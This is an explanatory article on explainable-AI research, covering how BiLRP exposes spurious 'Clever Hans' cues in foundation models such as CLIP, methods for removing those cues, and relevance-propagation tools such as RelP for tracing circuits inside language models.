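The classifiers in the 2019 study learned from images labelled by people, whereas foundation models mostly learn without such labels. Researchers at BIFOLD and its partners published a study of these models in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in March 2025. The figures here come from the 2024 preprint by Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues, *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*.

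Such a model turns each image into a list of numbers, called its representation, and gives similar images similar lists. There may be no class score to explain, so the researchers explained the similarity between two images instead. They measured it by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the products. A method called BiLRP divides this similarity among pairs of features, one from each image:

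Rᵢᵢ′ = Σₖ Rᵢ(Φₖ(x)) · Rᵢ′(Φₖ(x′))

Here Φₖ(x) is the k-th number in the representation of image x, and Rᵢ(Φₖ(x)) is the relevance that ordinary LRP assigns to feature i for that number. Feature i belongs to the first image and feature i′ to the second.

Suppose the representation has just one number, which is 4 for the first X-ray and 5 for the second. LRP traces the 4 to printed text (3) and the lungs (1), and the 5 to text (4) and the lungs (1). The similarity is 4 × 5 = 20. BiLRP assigns 12 of this to the text in both X-rays, 1 to the lungs in both, and 7 to text in one paired with lungs in the other, so the X-rays count as similar mainly because both have text on them.

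Kauffmann and colleagues found this pattern in PubMedCLIP, a version of the image model CLIP adapted to medical images. They used it to build a COVID-19 classifier with chest X-rays from two sources. The 2,597 older X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health were all from patients without the disease, while the 535 from a newer online collection included both positive and negative cases. The classifier reached 88.6% balanced accuracy, which is the average of its accuracy on positive and negative cases.

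The classifier got every image from the older source right. On the newer source, its balanced accuracy was 75.2%, and it wrongly flagged 40% of the negative cases, or about ten of only 25 images. BiLRP had traced the similarity between positive cases to text printed on the X-rays. This may explain the false alarms, since negative images from the same collection could contain similar text.

CLIP itself had the same weakness. It learns to match pictures with their captions, and text in a picture often helps it do so. BiLRP showed that CLIP represented two pictures of garbage trucks as similar partly because both had a logo in the corner. When the researchers put a logo on every image, the accuracy of a truck classifier built on CLIP fell from 85.0% to 80.5%.

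Two other models, SimCLR and Barlow Twins, relied on the trucks themselves, and their accuracy barely changed. Their trouble was with fish. Both models learn by matching different crops of the same photograph, and they can often do this using a person in the middle of the picture. On a balanced set of fish pictures that all contained people, accuracy fell from 82.2% to 78.6% for SimCLR and from 83.1% to 75.6% for Barlow Twins. Kauffmann and colleagues concluded that these faults come more from the training method than from the data. If so, collecting more images may not remove them.

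Their last example was a detector for manufacturing defects. It stores pictures of good products and scores a new picture by its distance from the most similar ones. Pixel heatmaps mostly highlighted the real defects, but also some of the background. The researchers then inserted a calculation that splits the image into coarse and fine patterns and puts it back together. This leaves the prediction unchanged but lets LRP assign relevance to each level of detail, which partly explains what matters about a pixel. The background relevance came mostly from very fine patterns that had nothing to do with defects.

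The detector got worse when the researchers switched to a better method of shrinking the photographs, which smooths out such patterns. Every picture now looked closer to normal, and the share of defects the detector missed rose from 4% to 26%. Its F1 score, which combines the share of defects caught with the share of alarms that are correct, fell from 0.92 to 0.80. The F1 score of PatchCore, a more sophisticated detector, fell from 0.92 to 0.85.

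BIFOLD's *How overlooked flawed prediction strategies propagate through commonly used machine learning models* describes foundation models like CLIP as a "single point of failure". This is a clear concern in pathology, because tissue images differ in colour and sharpness depending on the hospital's stains and scanners. *Do Histopathological Foundation Models Eliminate Batch Effects?* (2024) examines whether foundation models still encode these differences and whether this leads to wrong predictions. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) describes earlier work in which a model's representations of tissue images clustered by medical centre, and reports that BIFOLD researchers found similar effects.

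All of this evidence comes from images. Kauffmann and colleagues expected their approach to also work on language models but did not test it. *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models*, a review of the wider field, lists reliance on patterns in the prompt as the equivalent problem in language models.

### Removing the cue

Kauffmann and colleagues corrected the underlying models instead of each application. In CLIP, they removed the feature maps in an early layer that responded most strongly to text. A feature map is the grid of activations produced by one pattern detector. Accuracy on the truck pictures with added logos returned to 85.0%, and accuracy on the original pictures stayed the same. For the defect detector, they blurred the images first, which raised its F1 score from 0.80 to 0.93 under the new shrinking method, and PatchCore's from 0.85 to 0.96.

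These results show that the diagnoses were useful, but each correction was tested against the same change that had exposed the fault. Removing text detectors would also not suit an application that has to read signs. The main results do not include a corrected version of the X-ray model.

An earlier set of methods, Class Artifact Compensation (ClArC), corrects a finished classifier. Christopher Anders, Müller, Samek, Lapuschkin and others introduced it in 2022. It compares activations for images with and without the cue to find the direction in which the cue shifts them. One version then removes that component from every image:

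a′ = a − v(v·a) + v(v·z)

Here a is the list of activations in one layer, v is the cue's direction, scaled to length 1, and z is the average of a over images without the cue. If a = (3, 5), v = (0, 1) and z = (2, 1), the result is (3, 1). The first number stays the same, and the second changes from 5 to 1, its average over images without the cue.

This works well only if the cue and the real features lie in different directions; otherwise it removes useful information too. It also affects all classes, although a false cue for one class may be a valid feature of another. A later version, RR-ClArC, instead retrains the model with a penalty for responding to the cue, and can apply that penalty to selected classes only.

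Both versions need labels showing which images contain the cue. In 2024, Lorenz Linhardt, Müller and Montavon proposed a method that does not need these labels. It prunes a network pre-emptively by weakening the parts that played no role in explanations a person has approved, so nobody has to identify the false cue first.

Another approach, counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), alters an image just enough to change the classifier's answer. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) gives the example of a classifier for blond hair trained on few pictures of blond men. When CFKD alters a picture of a blond woman so that the classifier no longer considers her blond, the result is sometimes a picture of a blond man. An expert can see that the hair colour has not changed, so the new picture goes into the training set with the label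 "blond".

Delzer and Bender compared these methods using correct labels for the cue. The table gives average accuracy across the four combinations of class and cue, on versions of the data where the cue was linked to both classes.

| Task | False cue | Uncorrected | ClArC, removal | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark or bright square | Background brightness | 51.1% | 78.6% | 79.6% | 94.5% |
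| Smiling or not | Watermark strength | 51.3% | 65.9% | 68.7% | 79.6% |
| Cancer in tissue | Colour cast of the hospital | 55.3% | 72.1% | 81.3% | 78.7% |
| Stage of ovarian follicle | Follicle size | 72.5% | 76.6% | 79.8% | 83.9% |

CFKD performed best on six of the nine versions of the data. However, Bender helped invent it, and the "expert" in these experiments was a second model trained on unbiased data. On another version of the tissue images, where the cue was linked mainly to one class, neither CFKD nor RR-ClArC helped. A simple method that retrains only the network's last layer on a small balanced set performed best there.

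Labels from SpRAy usually weakened the corrections. For the smiling faces, RR-ClArC's accuracy fell from 68.7% to 57.0%. The validation sets also contained only two images of each rare combination, too few to choose reliably between versions of a corrected model.

The most recent BIFOLD method removes cues from the input. Schnake, Schöppenthau and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries*, describe each image as a sum of patterns from a fixed dictionary plus a remainder:

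x = α₁d₁ + α₂d₂ + … + d₀

Here d₁, d₂, … are the patterns, the α values are their strengths, and d₀ is whatever the dictionary does not capture. The method, DictXAI, chooses the strengths so that d₀ is small and most patterns are unused. It then passes relevance from the pixels to the patterns. If a pixel has a value of 10 and a watermark pattern supplies 8 of it, that pattern gets 80% of the pixel's relevance. An investigator sees a named pattern instead of a bright spot on a heatmap.

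To correct the model, the investigator subtracts the unwanted pattern from the image. Schnake and colleagues report that this keeps the false strategy from returning through another part of the network, as it can when someone removes only internal units. But the dictionary must contain patterns that resemble the cue. Otherwise, the cue ends up in the remainder, where the method cannot identify it.

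## Applying relevance propagation inside language models

Berlin researchers have also adapted LRP to language models, where it can trace an answer to parts of the model as well as to words in the prompt. This use belongs to **mechanistic interpretability**, the study of which internal parts of a neural network produce a behaviour, and how. The field shares some methods with explainable AI under different names. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) point out in *Matryoshka attribution* that mechanistic interpretability researchers rediscovered the method of multiplying an input by its gradient and renamed it "attribution patching".

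### Why the original rules fail on transformers

Most language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represent each token as a list of numbers. Every layer has two blocks. In the attention block, several **attention heads**, each with its own weights, copy information from one token to another. The **MLP block** then passes each token separately through a layer of neurons. Both blocks add their output to a running total, the **residual stream**, which later blocks take as input. At the end, the model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit.

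The basic LRP rule suits weighted sums followed by max(0, ·). Transformers also multiply and divide quantities that all depend on the input, which breaks the conservation of relevance.

Gates are the simplest case. In many recent models, the MLP block multiplies two signals so that one controls how much of the other gets through. For example, if y = x·x and x = 3, the output is 9 and the gradient is 6, so gradient times input gives 18, twice the output. The basic LRP rule, which matches gradient times input in simple networks, also doubles the relevance here. The **half rule** divides the relevance by two at each gate, which gives 9. Without it, the error grows with depth. After two such gates in a row, the output is 81, but gradient times input gives 324, four times the output.

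Normalisation has the opposite effect. Before a list of numbers enters a block, the model divides it by its root mean square, a measure of its typical size. For the list (1, 7), this is 5, so the 7 becomes 7/5 = 1.4. Gradient times input assigns 0.028 of this 1.4 to the 7 and −0.028 to the 1. These add up to zero because multiplying both numbers by the same factor would not change the result. Treating the 5 as a constant assigns the full 1.4 to the 7.

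An attention head adds up values from several tokens, weighted by how much attention it gives to each. The weights depend on the same tokens as the values, so an input affects the result through both. Relevance propagation usually handles this by treating the weights as constants. Relevance then goes to the tokens the head copied from, but not to whatever made the head attend to them.

| Part of the model | Calculation | Repair in the backward pass |
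|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | x / √(average of x²) | Treat the square root as a constant |
| Activation function | x · Φ(x), with Φ(x) between 0 and 1 | Treat Φ(x) as a constant |
| Attention | Σᵢ Aᵢvᵢ | Treat the weights Aᵢ as constants |
| Gate | u · v | Halve the relevance |

The repairs change only how relevance flows backward. The model's answers stay the same.

Several groups contributed to these rules. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) used an early adaptation of LRP to measure the relevance of attention heads. In 2022 Ameen Ali, Müller and others introduced the rules for attention and normalisation in *XAI for Transformers*. Early implementations of their method did not apply LRP to the MLP blocks, according to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025). The half rule dates from a 2019 study in which Leila Arras, Müller, Samek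 and others examined an older kind of language network.

AttnLRP, from Fraunhofer HHI in 2024, uses the half rule to send part of the relevance through the attention weights instead of treating them as constants. It can therefore also assign relevance to the tokens that directed a head's attention. MambaLRP, from Müller's group in the same year, extended LRP to Mamba models, which process text without attention. Two of its authors, Farnoush Rezaei Jafari and Oliver Eberle, later developed relevance patching.

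### From activation patching to relevance patching

**Activation patching** replaces one internal activation with its value from another input and measures the effect on the output. Suppose a model reads "Anna and Ben went to the park. Anna gave a ball to" and should continue with "Ben". A second prompt swaps the two people's roles, so the right answer is "Anna". A researcher runs the model on the first prompt but inserts one component's activation from the second. If the model now leans toward "Anna", that component helps determine who receives the ball. The component's effect is

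c = L(a′) − L(a)

a is the component's activation on the first prompt, and a′ is its activation on the second. L is the quantity of interest, such as the logit for "Ben" minus the logit for "Anna", and L(a′) is its value when a′ replaces a.

This tests cause and effect directly, but it needs a separate run for every component. The models in one study discussed below each have between 234 and 1,188 attention heads and MLP blocks, and at least 229,376 neurons.

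**Attribution patching**, proposed by Neel Nanda, estimates all the effects together from two forward runs and one backward pass:

c ≈ (a′ − a) · ∂L/∂a

It multiplies the change in activation by the gradient, which treats L as linear between a and a′. This approximation works badly in deep networks, whose gradients are noisy.

Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, replaced only the gradient:

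c ≈ (a′ − a) · ρ

The coefficient ρ comes from LRP. Multiplying a component's activation a by ρ gives its relevance, R = aρ. The method takes the same amount of computation as attribution patching. Rezaei Jafari and Eberle, who work at TU Berlin and BIFOLD, wrote the paper with Ashkan Khakzar and Nanda. The work began partly in MATS, a research training programme in AI safety.

The gate example shows the abilities and limits of the new coefficient. Let L = a² with a = 3. The table also includes integrated gradients, a slower method that averages the gradient over several points between the two activations.

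| Method | Estimated effect if a′ = 0 | Estimated effect if a′ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Activation patching (true effect) | −9 | −5 |
| Attribution patching | −18 | −6 |
| RelP with the half rule | −9 | −3 |
| Integrated gradients, 10 steps | −9.9 | −5.1 |

RelP is exact when the patch sets the activation to zero, because conservation makes the relevance equal the output. For the smaller change from 3 to 2, plain attribution patching is more accurate. Conservation alone therefore does not make RelP a better estimate of patching than attribution patching, and evidence that it is better has to come from experiments.

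### How closely RelP matches real patching

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used 100 pairs of prompts like the one about Anna and Ben. On eight models, they measured how strongly each method's estimates correlated with the results of activation patching. A correlation of 1 would mean the estimates followed the true effects perfectly.

| Model | MLP outputs: attribution patching / RelP | Attention outputs: attribution patching / RelP | Residual stream: attribution patching / RelP |
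|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.195 / 0.992 | 0.979 / 0.962 | 0.753 / 0.968 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.551 / 0.993 | 0.961 / 0.982 | 0.671 / 0.884 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.006 / 0.956 | 0.461 / 0.965 | 0.740 / 0.853 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.507 / 0.967 | 0.981 / 0.986 | 0.728 / 0.898 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.501 / 0.948 | 0.879 / 0.903 | 0.695 / 0.874 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.717 / 0.981 | 0.933 / 0.965 | 0.684 / 0.922 |
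| Qwen2-7B | 0.471 / 0.622 | 0.395 / 0.569 | 0.230 / 0.549 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.910 / 0.952 | 0.942 / 0.956 | 0.391 / 0.769 |

RelP did better than attribution patching in 23 of the 24 comparisons. The largest gain was for MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, where attribution patching had a correlation of 0.006 and RelP had one of 0.956. For attention outputs, the gains were mostly small, and RelP did slightly worse on GPT-2 Small.

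Both methods were weakest on Qwen2-7B, the largest model in the test. This result is a reason for caution about much larger systems, although one model is not enough to establish that size was the cause. Correlation is also unaffected by scale, so estimates that were all double the true values would score as well as accurate ones.

The second experiment searched Pythia-70M for **circuits**, small sets of components that together carry out one behaviour. The behaviour was making a verb agree with its subject, as in "the secretaries near the cars have". The components were features from a **sparse autoencoder**, a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a longer list of features, few of which are active at once. Researchers hope that each feature has a clearer meaning than a single neuron.

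The researchers kept the components with the highest scores and set the rest to their average activations. They then measured faithfulness:

faithfulness = (L(C) − L(∅)) / (L(M) − L(∅))

L(M) is the result for the whole model, L(C) for the circuit alone, and L(∅) for a model with every component set to its average. A score of 1 means the circuit does as well as the whole model.

RelP's circuits were about as faithful as those from integrated gradients with 10 steps, and somewhat more faithful when the components were neurons, but RelP needed only a fraction of the computation. About 100 features accounted for most of the behaviour, while it took roughly 1,500 neurons to account for half.

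Rezaei Jafari and colleagues acknowledged that they had tested only small and medium models, on tasks with ready-made prompt pairs and one-token answers. Tasks that call for long free-form answers lack both features. Users must also choose LRP rules for each type of model. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) proposes DynamicLRP, which avoids the need for a new set of rules for every architecture by applying rules to the basic operations that a program records while the model runs.

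### Tests by other researchers

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applied RelP to the individual neurons of Llama 3.1 8B. On a similar verb-agreement task, about 200 neurons were enough for near-perfect faithfulness, and RelP beat integrated gradients in almost every setting. The researchers, from Transluce and Stanford, had developed the same method at about the same time, so this is not a fully independent test.

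They also ran RelP on a public benchmark for finding circuits, scoring the connections between heads and MLP blocks in Llama 3.1. RelP and attribution patching both had an average error of 0.08, and integrated gradients had 0.10. RelP's large advantage in the original correlations did not carry over to this benchmark.

A later Stanford study by Arora, Acharya and colleagues was less favourable. They ranked attention heads and MLP blocks on the same benchmark, using 12 combinations of task and model. They kept the top-ranked components as the circuit, replaced the activations of the others with those from an altered prompt, and measured how much of the original behaviour remained as they enlarged the circuit. Higher scores are better, and a random ranking gets about 0.25.

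| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 0.46 |
| RelP, attention weights constant | 0.72 |
| RelP, attention weights not constant | 0.85 |
| Integrated gradients, 10 steps | 1.30 |
| AttnLRP | 1.32 |
| Matryoshka attribution | 2.06 |

Scores can exceed 1 because a circuit can favour the right answer more strongly than the whole model does. Matryoshka attribution, the study's own method, has an advantage because it learns its ranking by training on the quantity the benchmark measures. RelP also scored well below AttnLRP and integrated gradients on a second measure, which rewards small circuits.

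The treatment of attention explains part of the poor result. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues had not used the rule that holds attention weights constant in their own tests. At finding the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 Small, RelP scored 0.25 with that rule, no better than chance, and 1.41 without it. On Llama, dropping the rule lowered the score for the same task from 1.11 to 0.41, so whether the rule helps depends on the model. AttnLRP beat both versions on average and needed no more backward passes.

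Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, compared RelP with a version of integrated gradients on six tasks and five models. The two methods' scores for the same example had an average rank correlation of only 0.36. Their circuits for the same task shared 23% of the components found in either circuit, while circuits that integrated gradients found for two different tasks shared 56%. The circuit reported for a task therefore depends on the method used to find it, though these results don't show which method is right.

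Whether attribution patching needs replacing also depends on the model. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) tested it on models that control robots. The method's estimates had a correlation of 0.946 with true patching in GR00T N1.7, but in π0.5 it predicted the largest positive effect for a type of change whose true effect was negative.

*When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) attributes such errors to curvature, meaning that the gradient changes between the two activations. Its method keeps the gradient and adds a correction for this change, which requires at least one more backward pass. In the example with L = a², such a correction gives the exact answer for both patches, which RelP does not. Some error would remain in a real model, where the curves are more complicated.

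Activation patching usually changes one component at a time, so even perfect estimates of its results would not settle which components matter. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, give an example with three units, two of which always cancel each other out. Removing either one changes the answer, so both look essential, but removing both changes nothing. Their method searches for circuits with mathematical guarantees, though they tested it on image models, not language models.

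### Which units should receive relevance?

LRP can assign relevance to any internal unit, but the result is useful only if people can tell what that unit does. Many researchers have assumed that single neurons are a poor choice because one neuron may respond to several unrelated things. This is why the Pythia experiment used features from a sparse autoencoder instead.

Arora, Wu and colleagues dispute that assumption, arguing that earlier comparisons measured neurons in the wrong place, after the MLP block had mixed their activations. Measuring them before this step made circuits about 100 times smaller, and RelP closed the remaining gap between neurons and autoencoder features. Using single neurons also avoids the need for a second network, which always reproduces the original activations imperfectly.

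In a case study, the researchers asked Llama for the capital of the state containing Dallas. RelP identified 257 neurons, from which the researchers selected 23 whose automatically generated descriptions seemed meaningful. These fell into six groups, including one for Texas and one for naming a capital. When the researchers weakened the Texas group, the model named the capital of a different state. For most of 50 similar questions, adjusting a single neuron changed the top answer from the capital to the state. These results are good evidence that those neurons matter, but weaker evidence that the whole circuit is understandable, since the researchers chose the 23 by hand from the 257.

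PRISM, a 2025 method by Laura Kopf, Eberle and others, describes neurons and features that respond to several unrelated things. Most automatic tools give each neuron or feature a single description. PRISM groups the texts that activate it most strongly and describes each group separately. In the paper's tests, these descriptions were more accurate than those from existing methods. A researcher who uses RelP to find an important neuron could then use PRISM to check whether one description is enough.

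Researchers may understand what a neuron represents and still learn little from it about how a model handles a task in general. Li and Subramani found that, with RelP, 4.5% of a typical example's neuron circuit consisted of neurons that appeared in at least half of the examples for that task. For attention heads and MLP blocks, the figure was 78.4%. But these larger components were less specific to each task. Disabling a task's own circuit of heads and blocks reduced accuracy by 5.4 percentage points more than disabling another task's circuit, compared with 26.8 points for neurons.

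In Gemma-2-2B, autoencoder features were about as specific as neurons and only slightly more consistent, so they did not solve this problem. For now, neurons or features seem better for explaining a single answer, while heads and blocks mostly reveal mechanisms that many tasks share.

### Combinations of features and human similarity

A model's output sometimes depends on a combination of inputs. Symbolic XAI, which Schnake, Rezaei Jafari, Müller and others published in 2025, assigns relevance to logical relations between features, such as "this word and that word" or "this word but not that one". Suppose a model that scores reviews outputs 2 when given only "good", 0 when given only "not", and −3 when given both. The separate effects add up to 2, so the combination contributes −5. An ordinary heatmap has to divide that −5 between the two words, while Symbolic XAI can report it as the effect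 of "not" and "good" together. The researchers applied the method to text, images and quantum chemistry. The number of possible combinations grows quickly with the length of the input, so a user has to choose which relations to examine.

AligNet, the joint project with Google DeepMind, changes a model's representations instead of explaining them. Lukas Muttenthaler, Müller and colleagues first trained a model to imitate people's judgements about which of three images is the odd one out. They then used it to produce similar judgements for many more images and retrained existing vision models on those judgements. The retrained models matched human judgements of similarity more closely and performed better on unfamiliar kinds of images.

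This adjusts how a model groups objects overall but doesn't identify which neurons or features are responsible. A model can match human judgments about which pictures are similar and still rely on a logo or watermark for a particular decision, so methods that trace individual predictions remain necessary.
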